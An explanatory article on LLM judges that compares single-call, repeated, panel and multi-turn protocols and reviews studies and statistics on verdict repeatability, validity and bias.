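# Why one call to an LLM judge may be more stable than judging over several turns

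## What an LLM judge does and what it means for its verdicts to be stable

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, compare or label the output of another model. Developers use them to rank chatbots, compare versions of a product, filter training data and supply the preference signals that other models learn from. An item is what the judge evaluates, such as a question with one answer or with two competing answers. A verdict is the score, preference or label that the judge returns for that item.

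An LLM judge can return different verdicts on the same item even when the request is identical. Some evaluators accept the verdict from a single request, and some send the same request many times and pool the results. Others let the judge deliberate, either by reviewing its own verdict or by exchanging criticism with other models. Comparisons of these approaches need to specify what "stable" means, because the word can refer to several properties and a judge may have one without the others.

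### Where the method comes from

Open-ended answers are hard to grade automatically. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference text, so a good answer that is worded differently scores badly, and many questions have no reference text. Human raters can grade these answers, but they are slow and expensive.

Using language models as judges became standard with MT-Bench. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the approach and studied it systematically. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing, maths and coding. The researchers collected answers from six chat models and asked human experts and LLM judges which were better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the experts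 agreed with one another. Zheng and colleagues valued LLM judges for saving labour and for giving an explanation with each score, which a reader can check.

### Pairwise and pointwise judging

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field, write the judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), which takes n candidate answers and returns a result R. With one candidate the judging is pointwise, and the result is usually a score. With two it is pairwise, and the result is a preference or a tie. A short pairwise prompt might read:

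> Here are a question and two answers. Decide which answer is more accurate and more useful to the person who asked. Ignore the order of the answers and their length. Give your reasons in two or three sentences, then finish with a single letter: A, B, or T for a tie.

The question and both answers follow in the same prompt, and a program reads the final letter from the model's reply. For pointwise judging, the evaluator includes only one answer and asks for a number, often from 1 to 10.

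Pointwise judging takes fewer judgments than pairwise judging when there are many models. Six models answering 80 questions need 480 scores, while comparing every pair of models needs 15 × 80 = 1,200 comparisons. With twenty models, the figures are 1,600 and 15,200. But single scores may miss small differences between answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected the scores to fluctuate more than pairwise preferences when the judge model changes.

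A weakness of pairwise verdicts is that they don't show how much better the judge found the winner. A judge that would score two answers 8.1 and 8.2 may still name a winner, and that verdict looks as decisive as it would if the scores were 9 and 3. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, calls it a "pairwise–pointwise gap" when the preference looks firm but the scores hardly differ.

Pairwise prompts also have to put one answer first, which can lead to position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, preferred the first and called it more detailed. When the researchers swapped the answers, it preferred the other one, which now came first, and again called its choice more detailed. Their remedy was to call the judge twice, once in each order, and record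 a tie unless the same answer won both times.

### Judging protocols

A call is one request to the judge model, which replies with one completion (the text it generates). A call has a fresh context if its prompt contains no earlier conversation. Protocols differ mainly in what each call's prompt contains.

| Protocol | What each call's prompt contains | Where the final verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
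| Single-call judging | The grading criteria and the item, in a fresh context | The one completion |
| Repeated independent calls | The same criteria and item every time, and nothing from the other calls | A majority vote or an average |
| Panel | The criteria and the item, for each of several different models | A vote or an average across the models |
| Meta-judge | In the last call, the item and the verdicts of other judges | The last model, which picks one of those verdicts or writes its own |
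| Multi-turn judging | The item and everything in the conversation so far | Usually the last turn |
| Debate | The item and the other models' verdicts and criticisms | The last round, or a vote after it |

Judges can write different amounts of reasoning within a single call. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing judges, includes one judge prompted to give only the preferred response, with no explanation, and another prompted to write its own reference answer, analyse both responses and then decide. Both count as single-call judging here. An evaluator can change the number of calls and the amount of written reasoning independently.

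*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran each LLM-based metric ten times on 200 instances per task, in independent calls to the same judge model. It calls what this tests within-judge stability and treats agreement between different judge models as a separate question. A panel deals with that second question, and *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) uses one made up of several diverse models in place of a single judge.

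The most important difference between these protocols is whether their calls are independent or chained. Calls are chained if a later prompt includes an earlier call's output, as in multi-turn judging and debate, and independent otherwise, as in repeated calls and panels. A meta-judge combines the two, since the first judges work separately and the last call depends on all of them.

Suppose each fresh call to a judge has an 80 percent chance of returning the correct verdict on some item. The majority verdict of three independent calls is then correct 89.6 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If the second and third calls instead receive the first verdict and repeat it, the majority is correct only 80 percent of the time. In a real conversation, a later turn may correct a mistake or lead the judge to abandon a correct verdict, and this calculation doesn't show which happens more often.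 But the gain from repeated calls in this example depends on their independence, so a benefit from independent calls is not evidence that conversation helps, and harm from conversation is not evidence against independent calls.

The two are easy to confuse partly because a conversation also consists of several calls. The software typically resends the whole transcript to the model at each turn, so a five-turn conversation takes five calls, each with a longer prompt than the last.

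Papers use "multi-turn" in different senses. Every MT-Bench item is a two-turn dialogue, and Zheng and colleagues have a section on the "multi-turn judge". They tried splitting each dialogue across two prompts, but the judge then had trouble locating the assistant's earlier response. So they put both complete conversations into one prompt and asked for one verdict. By the definitions above, this is single-call judging, even though the dialogue has two turns. Li and colleagues use "multi-turn interaction" to mean that the judge questions the candidate models and grades their answers. Those exchanges produce new material to judge, whereas in multi-turn judging proper the material stays the same and only the discussion of it grows.

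Some pipelines chain calls without passing a verdict from one to the next. For maths questions, Zheng and colleagues had the judge model first solve the problem on its own, then placed that solution in the grading prompt as a reference. The second call depends on the first, but its prompt contains no earlier verdict for the judge to keep or change.

### Repeatability, validity and bias

Repeatability is how often the same judge gives the same verdict on an identical input. An input is identical only if the question, the answers and their order, the wording of the prompt, the model and its settings all stay the same. These settings include temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next token (a word or a piece of one). If the prompt wording or the order of the answers changes between calls, differences in the verdicts can come from prompt sensitivity or position bias as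 well as chance.

Validity is how well the verdicts match the quality they are supposed to measure. Evaluators usually check it by comparing the verdicts with human ratings or with labels they know to be correct. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, distinguish validity from reliability using the example of a weather forecasting model, which is reliable if it gives similar predictions for the same day, even when some of them are wrong.

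Bias is a tendency to judge in one direction for reasons unrelated to the answer's quality. Besides position bias, Zheng and colleagues describe verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, and self-enhancement bias, a preference for the judge's own output. In pointwise judging, bias often takes the form of severity, a rater's systematic tendency to score low or high. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) borrows this term from research on human examiners.

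A judge can have any one of these three properties without the other two. The table compares four invented judges on 100 pairs of answers. The better answer comes first in exactly 50 pairs, and the judges never declare a tie. The flip rate is the share of repeated verdicts on a pair, with the same prompt, that differ from the most common verdict.

| How the judge decides | Flip rate | Correct verdicts | Choices of the first answer |
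|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Picks the answer whose opening word comes earlier in the alphabet | 0% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Picks the better answer with probability 0.8 on each call | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Picks the first answer with probability 0.75, whatever the answers contain | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable but no more accurate than a coin flip. The alphabetical judge is also repeatable, but it has no position bias. It is biased towards early letters, which a test that swaps the answers would not detect. The judge with the 80 percent chance is the most useful of the four but less repeatable than the first two, so someone choosing by flip rate alone would prefer either of them. The last judge has bias and neither of the other properties.

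Validity also depends on how the evaluator will use the verdict. Suppose three essays deserve 4, 6 and 8, and a judge gives them 3, 5 and 7 every time. The judge ranks them correctly, but if the pass mark is 6, it fails the second essay, which should pass.

Researchers use the word "reliability" in different ways. For Schroeder and Wood-Doughty it means consistency across repeated judgments of the same responses. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) includes consistency across reworded prompts, and requires a judge to show this before it is compared with humans. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also includes validity, robustness to bias, whether different judges make the same errors, and whether an outsider can audit the process. A judge that is reliable by one paper's definition may not be by another's, so the narrower terms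 are safer.

### Measures of agreement

Yagubyan defines the flip rate of an item over N repeated verdicts as

FR = 1 − max(count) / N

where max(count) is the number of verdicts for the most common outcome. If a judge gives 50 verdicts on a pair of answers, 43 for A and 7 for B, the flip rate is 1 − 43/50 = 0.14, or 14 percent. With two possible outcomes it cannot exceed 50 percent. If the judge may also declare a tie, the ceiling is about 67 percent.

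The flip rate measures how often a judge's verdict differs from the majority verdict, which an evaluator who makes only one call never learns. At a flip rate of 14 percent, the chance that two fresh calls disagree is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24 percent, not 14 percent, because either call can be the one that returns the minority verdict.

A judge's flip rate also depends on what stays fixed between calls. Suppose an evaluator shuffles the order of the answers on every call to guard against position bias, and counts the votes by answer. A judge that always picks the first answer then splits its votes about evenly and gets a flip rate near 50 percent. The same judge has a flip rate of zero when the order is fixed.

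Several older statistics from research on human raters turn up in this literature as well.

**Cohen's kappa** measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce: observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. The sets can come from two raters or, as McHugh notes in a guide for health researchers, from one rater on two occasions. If two runs of a judge agree on 90 of 100 items, but each run returns A on 90 of them, chance alone predicts 82 percent agreement and kappa is only 0.44. (For the judge that always picks the first answer, chance agreement is 100 percent and kappa is zero divided by zero.)

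**Intraclass correlation** suits numerical scores. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) explains reliability as true variance divided by true variance plus error variance, so a value near 1 means the scores differ mostly because the items differ. The coefficient has ten forms, which differ partly in whether a constant offset between two sets of scores counts as disagreement.

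**McDonald's omega** estimates how much of the variation in a combined score reflects one quantity that its parts share and how much is error. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty apply it to repeated verdicts, with 100 judgments per question, and treat the judge's "true" judgment as the shared quantity. They assume that errors in different calls are unrelated, which is reasonable for independent calls but much less so for successive turns of one conversation.

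Omega measures the reliability of the combined score, so it rises with the number of calls. If single verdicts have a reliability of 0.5, omega over 100 equally good independent calls is about 0.99. That figure is fair for the pooled result, but it would badly mislead someone who plans to call the judge once, because the reliability of a single call is still 0.5.

Intraclass correlation and omega also depend on the items. If a judge's scores have an error variance of 0.5, its intraclass correlation is 0.9 on a varied set of answers with a true variance of 4.5, but 0.5 on a set of very similar answers with a true variance of 0.5. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gives a similar warning about KR-20, which measures how consistently the lines of a checklist rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.52 both for a judge's verdicts and for labels without any error,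 so treating it as a grade for the judge would mistake a property of the test for one of the judge. Flip rates also depend on the items, since close pairs flip more easily than lopsided ones, but an evaluator can at least report them item by item.

### Two kinds of drift

Judgment drift is a change in a judge's verdicts that changes in the judged output don't explain. Ordinary run-to-run variation makes verdicts less repeatable by scattering them around the same average, while drift moves the average itself. Verdicts can therefore drift over time even if repeated runs on any given day produce identical results.

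Drift within a conversation occurs when a judge gives a verdict, is challenged or asked to reconsider, and later gives a different verdict on the same answer. The flip rate is a poor measure of this because it doesn't depend on the order of the verdicts. Over five turns, it is 40 percent for both A, A, B, B, B and A, B, B, A, B, although the judge changed its verdict once in the first sequence and went back and forth in the second. Studies of conversations therefore often count changes from the first verdict instead.

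Drift over weeks or between model versions happens outside any conversation. An evaluator might send the same prompt in March and in June and get systematically lower scores in June, perhaps because the provider replaced the model behind the name or someone edited the grading instructions. Starting a fresh context removes what a conversation has added, but it doesn't reverse a change to the model, so single-call judging is as vulnerable to this kind of drift as any other protocol.

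Detecting whether a judge has changed over time requires a fixed set of items that it scores again at intervals. Sunkavalli, who studied twelve judge models as graders of student essays, had every judge score the same twelve essays at temperature zero at the start of data collection, when the day changed, and at the end. Several of the model names were aliases that a provider can point at a different model, so a judge could have changed while its name stayed the same.

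## The case for one call with one rubric

A rubric is a written set of grading criteria, usually with a description of what earns each score. The simplest way to use one is to put the whole rubric and the answer into one prompt, call the judge once in a fresh context, and accept the verdict. The evaluator can't see the random error in that verdict without repeating the call. The argument for stopping at one call is that adding anything more, such as a second judge, a second turn or a formula for combining scores, gives the verdict another way to change.

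### Why fewer steps could mean steadier verdicts

A single-call judge has one prompt, which can stay fixed for the whole evaluation. A pipeline of five judges has five prompts and perhaps five models, and a change to any of them can shift the results. Each judge must also reply in a format a program can read. If 1 percent of replies are unreadable, single-call judging loses 1 percent of its verdicts, while a protocol that needs five readable replies per item loses about 5 percent.

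Using several judges also requires a rule for combining their verdicts, and the choice of rule can greatly affect the result. Suppose five judges each check an answer against a different criterion. The answer meets all five criteria, and each judge correctly passes it 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the answer must pass every check, it passes overall only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). If four passes are enough, it passes 98 percent of the time. A single call needs no separate rule because the judge model weighs the criteria itself, though the evaluator can't see exactly how.

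A single call in a fresh context also contains no earlier verdict for the judge to stick to or abandon under pressure. That is an advantage over multi-turn judging and debate, but not over repeated independent calls or separate calls for each criterion.

A single call also has practical advantages. Grading 500 answers on five criteria takes 500 calls if one prompt covers all the criteria, and 2,500 if each criterion has its own prompt. Someone who disputes a grade can read one prompt and one reply, whereas in a debate they would have to work out which message changed the outcome.

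### Anthropic's judge for research reports

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, came to favour a single call while building a product. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post from June of that year, describes a tool in which a lead agent plans a search and sends other agents to look for information in parallel. The result is a free-form report with citations. Two runs can reach a good report by different routes, so the team couldn't simply check each run against a list of expected steps. They used an LLM judge with five criteria:

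- factual accuracy: do the claims match the sources?
- citation accuracy: do the cited sources match the claims attached to them?
- completeness: does the report cover everything the user asked for?
- source quality: does it rely on primary sources over weaker secondary ones?
- tool efficiency: did the system use the right tools a reasonable number of times?

The team tried several judges, each evaluating one component. They found that one call with one prompt, returning a score from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass-fail grade, was the most consistent and the closest to human judgment.

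Anthropic published no figures with this finding, so readers can't tell how large the advantage was or how many reports it was based on. The post also doesn't define "consistent", which could mean that the judge repeated its scores on the same report or that it applied the same standard to different reports. Anthropic compared the single call with a set of judges that divided the work between them. None of those judges reconsidered a verdict over several turns, so the finding isn't direct evidence about multi-turn judging.

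The single call worked especially well for test questions with a clear answer, such as one asking which pharmaceutical companies have the three largest research budgets. The judge mostly has one thing to check in those cases, so they are a weak test of whether it can grade five criteria at once. Human testers noticed that early versions of the system chose search-optimized content farms over academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic gives this as an example of what automated evaluation misses, although source quality was one of the judge's criteria.

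### The RAND comparison of five grading methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, provide the numbers that Anthropic's post lacks. They compared five ways of using a language model to score open-ended answers:

- Single rubric: one call with the instructions, the scoring scale, the question and the answer.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric into a more structured one, with a persona for the judge, explicit decision steps and examples.
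- List of items: the judge checks one item per call and returns 0 or 1, and a program adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an optimisation algorithm sets their weights using 85 synthetic graded examples.
- Prompt optimisation: DSPy, a software framework, repeatedly revises the prompt to reduce its error on synthetic examples.

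They ran these methods with five models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku) on four benchmarks with expert human grades. PERSUADE has 235 argumentative essays by school students. HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests, graded for how far the model complied. BioTAQ has 48 answers about laboratory biology, each with its own list of 1 to 22 grading items. TwistDNA has 70 attempts by AI agents to obtain a DNA sequence through a supplier's software interface.

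The measure was normalised mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, rescaled to allow comparison across benchmarks. On TwistDNA's scale of 0 to 6, an error of 0.05 is 0.3 points.

The report's main result is that the single rubric reduced this error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That reduction is relative to weaker judge models, not to the four more complex methods. On TwistDNA, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.038, compared with 0.129 for the baseline, GPT-4.1 nano. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.098, compared with 0.346 for the baseline, Prometheus 1, an older open model trained for grading. Both baselines also used single-rubric prompts, so the 9 to 25 points mostly reflect the benefit of a better model.

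Comparing the methods on the same model is fairer, so the table below gives the errors for GPT-4.1, where lower is better. The "split criteria" column shows criteria decomposition for the first two benchmarks and list of items for the other two.

| Benchmark | Single rubric | Split criteria | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| HarmBench | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
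| BioTAQ | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| TwistDNA | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

Across the five models, the single rubric had a lower error than criteria decomposition in all ten comparisons, and a lower error than DSPy in 19 of 20. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimised prompts fitted the synthetic examples too closely. On TwistDNA, four of the five models had exactly the same error with DSPy, as would happen if the optimised prompts led them all to give the same scores. Metaprompting made little difference on PERSUADE, but on HarmBench it left every model with a larger error than Prometheus.

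The results are more mixed for rubrics that list several items. On TwistDNA, scoring one item per call was worse than scoring all the items in one call for all five models. On BioTAQ, it was worse for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o but better for the three smaller models, and it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. The researchers suggest that smaller models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt. However, with only 48 answers, the confidence intervals overlap.

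It is debatable how much of this result is due to splitting the criteria, because criteria decomposition also changed the rubric's wording and added weights learned from synthetic data. Either change could have caused the larger errors. The report's significance tests compare each method only with the baseline model, not with the other methods. Dev and colleagues ran each pipeline once, at temperature zero, so they measured accuracy but not repeatability. The study is a good reason to try the simple prompt first, but it can't show that one call gives the steadiest verdicts.

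The cost advantage over people is much clearer. The researchers recruited three non-experts to grade essays and three to grade biology answers. GPT-4.1 with a single rubric had significantly lower error than the human graders on the essays and did not differ significantly from them on the biology answers. It cost less than a thousandth as much.

### One call for all criteria, or one for each

Anthropic's later advice differs from its 2025 finding. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests writing a clear rubric for each dimension of a task and grading each one with an isolated judge, instead of using one judge for all of them. It also recommends checking the judges closely against human experts and letting the judges answer "Unknown" when they lack information, and it warns that vague rubrics lead to inconsistent judgments. The guide says isolated judges can help but gives no data. Google's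 *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, on Chrome for Developers, likewise tells readers to write three separate prompts for three criteria.

Neither guide recommends judging over several turns. Each isolated judge still makes one call in a fresh context, so the guides differ only in how much to ask in that call.

The usual reason for asking about fewer criteria in each call is the halo effect, which psychologists first described in human raters. A good or bad impression of one quality affects the ratings of the others. Language models may show a similar effect for an additional reason, because they write one token at a time and each token depends on the text before it. When a model reaches the third criterion, its verdicts on the first two are already in its context. This weakens one of the main arguments for a single call, which is that it keeps earlier verdicts out of the context.

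In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the other criteria in a call affect a verdict. They had judges grade the same medical conversations with one criterion per call and with up to ten per call. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, 89 percent of individual verdicts matched, but only 36 percent of conversations had the same verdict on every criterion. If disagreements were unrelated, 89 percent agreement on each of ten criteria would produce a full match in about 30 percent of conversations. Reordering the criteria was enough to flip some verdicts. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because repeated runs with different random seeds agreed at least 98 percent of the time.

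### Leniency in large rulesets

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, studied the same problem with many more rules and found that the verdicts shift mostly in one direction. They simplified OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, to 57 short rules. Six judge models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, assessed 500 scenarios, such as a user's question and an AI's response. Each judge was given every rule in a separate call, and also all 57 rules in one call. The researchers repeated each call five times at temperature 1 and averaged the results.

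The judge could answer that a response violated the rules, that it didn't, or that it was unsure, which the researchers coded as 1, 0 and ½. Since breaking any rule breaks the ruleset, the verdict on the full ruleset should equal the highest of the separate verdicts. They call a judge inconsistent on scenario s when

Y_C(s) ≠ max Y_cᵢ(s)

where Y_C is the verdict on the full ruleset C, and Y_cᵢ is the verdict on rule i alone. If a judge finds no violation in the full ruleset but finds that one of its rules is violated when it sees that rule alone, it is inconsistent.

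In one scenario, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The AI calls it generally safe, gives typical doses and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Liao and colleagues show on their project page that Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this reply for violating the rule against giving regulated advice when the prompt contained only that rule. When the prompt contained all 57 rules, it flagged no violations.

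Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10 to 30 percent of scenarios with two rules and on 40 to 80 percent with all 57. Depending on the judge, how often it found a violation changed by a statistically significant amount for 65 to 79 percent of the rules, and nearly all of these changes were towards leniency. Many of the largest changes were on style rules, such as "Be warm". But judges also became more lenient about staying within an agreed scope of autonomy and trying to prevent imminent real-world harm, which the Model Spec places at its highest level of authority.

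The judges' reading of the individual rules changed, so the problem wasn't simply how they combined their verdicts. In one version of the full-ruleset prompt, they had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, and the overall verdict almost always followed from that list.

However, some of the growth in inconsistency follows from the definition. Suppose a judge flags 2 percent of scenarios for each rule when it checks that rule alone, the flags are independent, and the full-ruleset call never finds a violation. The judge would be inconsistent on 4 percent of scenarios with two rules and on 68 percent with 57 (1 − 0.98⁵⁷), even though its leniency on each rule hadn't changed. The comparison of individual rules doesn't have this problem, so the leniency is real, but the 40 to 80 percent figure overstates it for any one rule.

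It is also unclear which verdict is right, because the Model Spec has no answer key. Courts often read each provision of a law in light of the rest, and a judge model could reasonably do the same. A short factual reply might violate "Be creative" if that were the only rule, but few people who had read the whole document would object to it. This defence of reading rules together is much weaker for rules that are supposed to have no exceptions.

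Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Prompting was unreliable. Requiring a verdict on each rule reduced inconsistency in three of the six judges but increased it in two, including Claude Haiku 5.5.
- Training worked better. They rewarded Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, when its verdict on the full ruleset matched the one implied by its separate verdicts. Inconsistency fell from 70.9 to 37.5 percent on new scenarios. The model changed 36.4 percent of its full-ruleset verdicts but only 3.7 percent of its verdicts on individual rules.
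- Rewriting the rules also helped. In a procedure called RuleForge, one agent revises the ruleset to make it less ambiguous while another looks for scenarios that are still unclear. The two best rulesets from ten runs made 17.8 and 21.4 percent of scenarios consistent and only 4 percent inconsistent.

Both rewritten rulesets state which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. But stating priorities doesn't reliably make judges more consistent by itself. When the researchers added the Model Spec's original levels of authority to the 57 rules, inconsistency fell in three judges, rose in two and didn't clearly change in the sixth.

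Yu and colleagues also trained judges to match their own one-criterion verdicts. For Qwen3-8B, the share of answers to scientific questions where the verdicts matched on every criterion rose from 22 to 59 percent. For Qwen3-32B on the medical conversations, the share stayed at 36 percent.

### How these results could fit together

Part of the conflict is about what each study measured. Anthropic didn't define consistency, the RAND researchers measured distance from expert grades, and Yu and Liao and their colleagues compared two ways of asking the same judge. A judge could give nearly the same verdicts each time it is asked the same way, yet give different verdicts when it sees the full rubric than when it sees one criterion. So a single call could be the most repeatable option in Anthropic's tests and still judge individual criteria too leniently.

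The number of criteria also matters. Anthropic's judge had five, and Liao and colleagues found the most inconsistency with 57. But even on a benchmark with three criteria, Qwen3-32B gave the same three verdicts in joint and separate calls for only 41 percent of answers.

I think the most useful distinction is between an overall grade and a set of requirements.

An overall grade lets strengths make up for weaknesses. The experts who graded the PERSUADE essays gave each one a single overall score, so a judge that reads the whole rubric and returns one score is doing the same task. A weighted sum of subscores may not reproduce the experts' score. When a rubric is instead a set of requirements that must all be met, one violation means failure, so leniency on a single rule can turn a fail into a pass.

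Evidence on which approach is more accurate is limited, but some of it favours separate calls. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 criteria and found that judging one criterion at a time was more accurate than judging the whole checklist. However, the reference labels came from agreement among language models, and humans checked only a sample of 160. The way the researchers chose test cases may also favour separate calls, because they kept only criteria on which four judges had disagreed when reading the whole checklist. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites another study, on essay scoring and instruction following, in which separate calls tended to improve agreement with humans and more complex rubrics reduced it.

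In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the same three LLM judges with the whole rubric in one call and with one criterion per call, using samples from seven benchmarks with human labels. Their main aim was to compare these judges with two decision models, which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. Each decision model was significantly less accurate than the LLM judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons under either setup. The choice of setup didn't change the study's conclusions, but this is only indirect evidence on which setup is more accurate. They also note that separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria but raise the cost by much less.

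## The case for repeating the call and pooling the verdicts

A single call doesn't show the evaluator how easily the verdict could have gone the other way. Unless the temperature is zero, a language model picks its tokens partly at random, so each reply is one of many it could have written. Suppose a judge prefers answer A in 99 of every 100 calls on one item and in 55 of every 100 on another. One call on each item will probably return A both times, and the two verdicts will look equally firm. Ten calls on each would usually show the difference.

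Pooling the verdicts by majority vote or averaging should make the result vary less from one evaluation to the next. The spread of the verdicts also shows which items are hard for the judge to decide.

### An early statement of the argument

In December 2024, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty argued for repeating the call and pooling the verdicts. Many researchers were setting the temperature to zero, or fixing the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), and treating identical outputs as a sign of reliability. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness". The evaluator samples one reply and then reproduces it on every run. In their example, a judge assesses a medical imaging model and its one fixed reply happens to miss a critical weakness, so running the judge again would miss it too.

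For their experiment they took 55 questions from three benchmarks: BBH, which has hard reasoning problems, SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, and MT-Bench. Five small open models answered each question, and three other small models then judged which of the five answers was best. Each judge did this 100 times per question at each of five temperatures, with the answers in the same order every time. They summarised the results with McDonald's omega:

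ω = (Σλᵢ)² / ((Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢᵢ + 2Σθᵢⱼ)

Here λᵢ is how strongly the i-th verdict reflects the judge's "true" judgment, θᵢᵢ is the error variance of that verdict, and θᵢⱼ is the covariance between the errors of the i-th and j-th verdicts, which is assumed to be zero.

At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.7 is questionable or worse. Lowering the temperature made one judge steadier on BBH but another less steady. At temperature zero, omega was exactly 1 for every judge and benchmark, but by the fixed-randomness argument, this doesn't show whether the repeated verdict is typical. Omega was about 0.99 on an easier task, where the judges only had to mark an answer right or wrong and had the correct answer in the prompt.

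These figures are for the pool of 100 verdicts, not for one call. If the calls were equally good, an omega of 0.7 would imply a reliability of about 0.02 for a single verdict, which is almost pure noise. That seems too low even for small judges. The statistical model may fit the data badly, since the verdicts are letters with no natural order and MT-Bench contributed only eight questions. Zhu recommends also computing such coefficients on error-free labels, to see how much of their value comes from the items. The study supports repeating the call more convincingly than it measures how much judges vary.

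### Fifty verdicts on every question

Yagubyan's Coin Flip study, from June 2026, measures the variation more directly. It uses 29 tasks in ten categories, including writing, coding, maths and ethics. Each task has one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, and Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good but differed in style or approach. Two OpenAI models compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and could declare a tie. They also scored each answer alone 50 times, from 1 to 10. A smaller experiment repeated the comparisons ten times at temperature 0.

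| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Questions with a flip rate of zero | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Questions with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Mean flip rate at temperature zero | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Mean gap between the two answers' scores | 0.19 points | 0.36 points |

The mean flip rate across both judges was 13.6 percent, but the medians were low, so a typical question was much steadier than that. About 28 percent of the questions had flip rates above 20 percent and accounted for most of the instability. The highest rate was 56 percent, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict, a tie, came up in only 44 percent of calls.

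The unstable questions were mostly in writing, coding and reasoning, but they often differed between the two judges. On one maths question, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 46 percent, while GPT-4.1-mini's was zero.

The pointwise scores for the answers were nearly equal, and the small differences in the table were not statistically significant overall. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, several times larger than those differences. Yagubyan takes this as evidence of the pairwise–pointwise gap. That reading fits the questions with high flip rates, but it is less convincing for the 18 cases in which a judge gave the same verdict 50 times in a row, because a slight but real preference would also produce identical verdicts and nearly equal scores. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room on the scale for such a preference to show.

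Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 verdicts and checked how often each sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6 percent of the time. Reaching 90 percent took about three verdicts, and reaching 95 percent took 11. For the 14 steadiest questions, three verdicts were enough to reach 95 percent. For the other 15, it took 15 verdicts to reach 90 percent, and even 50 did not reach 95 percent.

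These numbers probably overstate the problem for ordinary evaluations, where one answer is often clearly better. The study used only 29 questions and two small judge models from one provider. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between calls, so position bias could have caused some of the flips, including those at temperature zero. The study has no human labels, and Yagubyan calls a verdict "incorrect" when it differs from the judge's own majority, which may be wrong.

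### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose a judge has two possible verdicts on an item and returns the more common one with probability p on each independent call. For an odd number of calls n, the majority verdict is the common one with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k calls out of n. For three calls this is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). With p = 0.86, it comes to 0.636 + 0.311, or about 0.95.

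| Chance of the common verdict on one call | 3 calls | 5 calls | 11 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

A majority vote needs few calls when the judge returns the same verdict on most of them, but many more when two verdicts are almost equally likely. If each call has a probability of p = 0.55 of returning the more likely verdict, it would take roughly 270 calls for the majority to have a 95 percent chance of matching that verdict.

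An average flip rate is a poor guide to how many calls an evaluation needs, because it combines many questions that need only one call with some where extra calls barely help. If every question in the Coin Flip study had the mean flip rate of 13.6 percent, three calls would have returned the common verdict about 95 percent of the time. They actually did so only 90 percent of the time.

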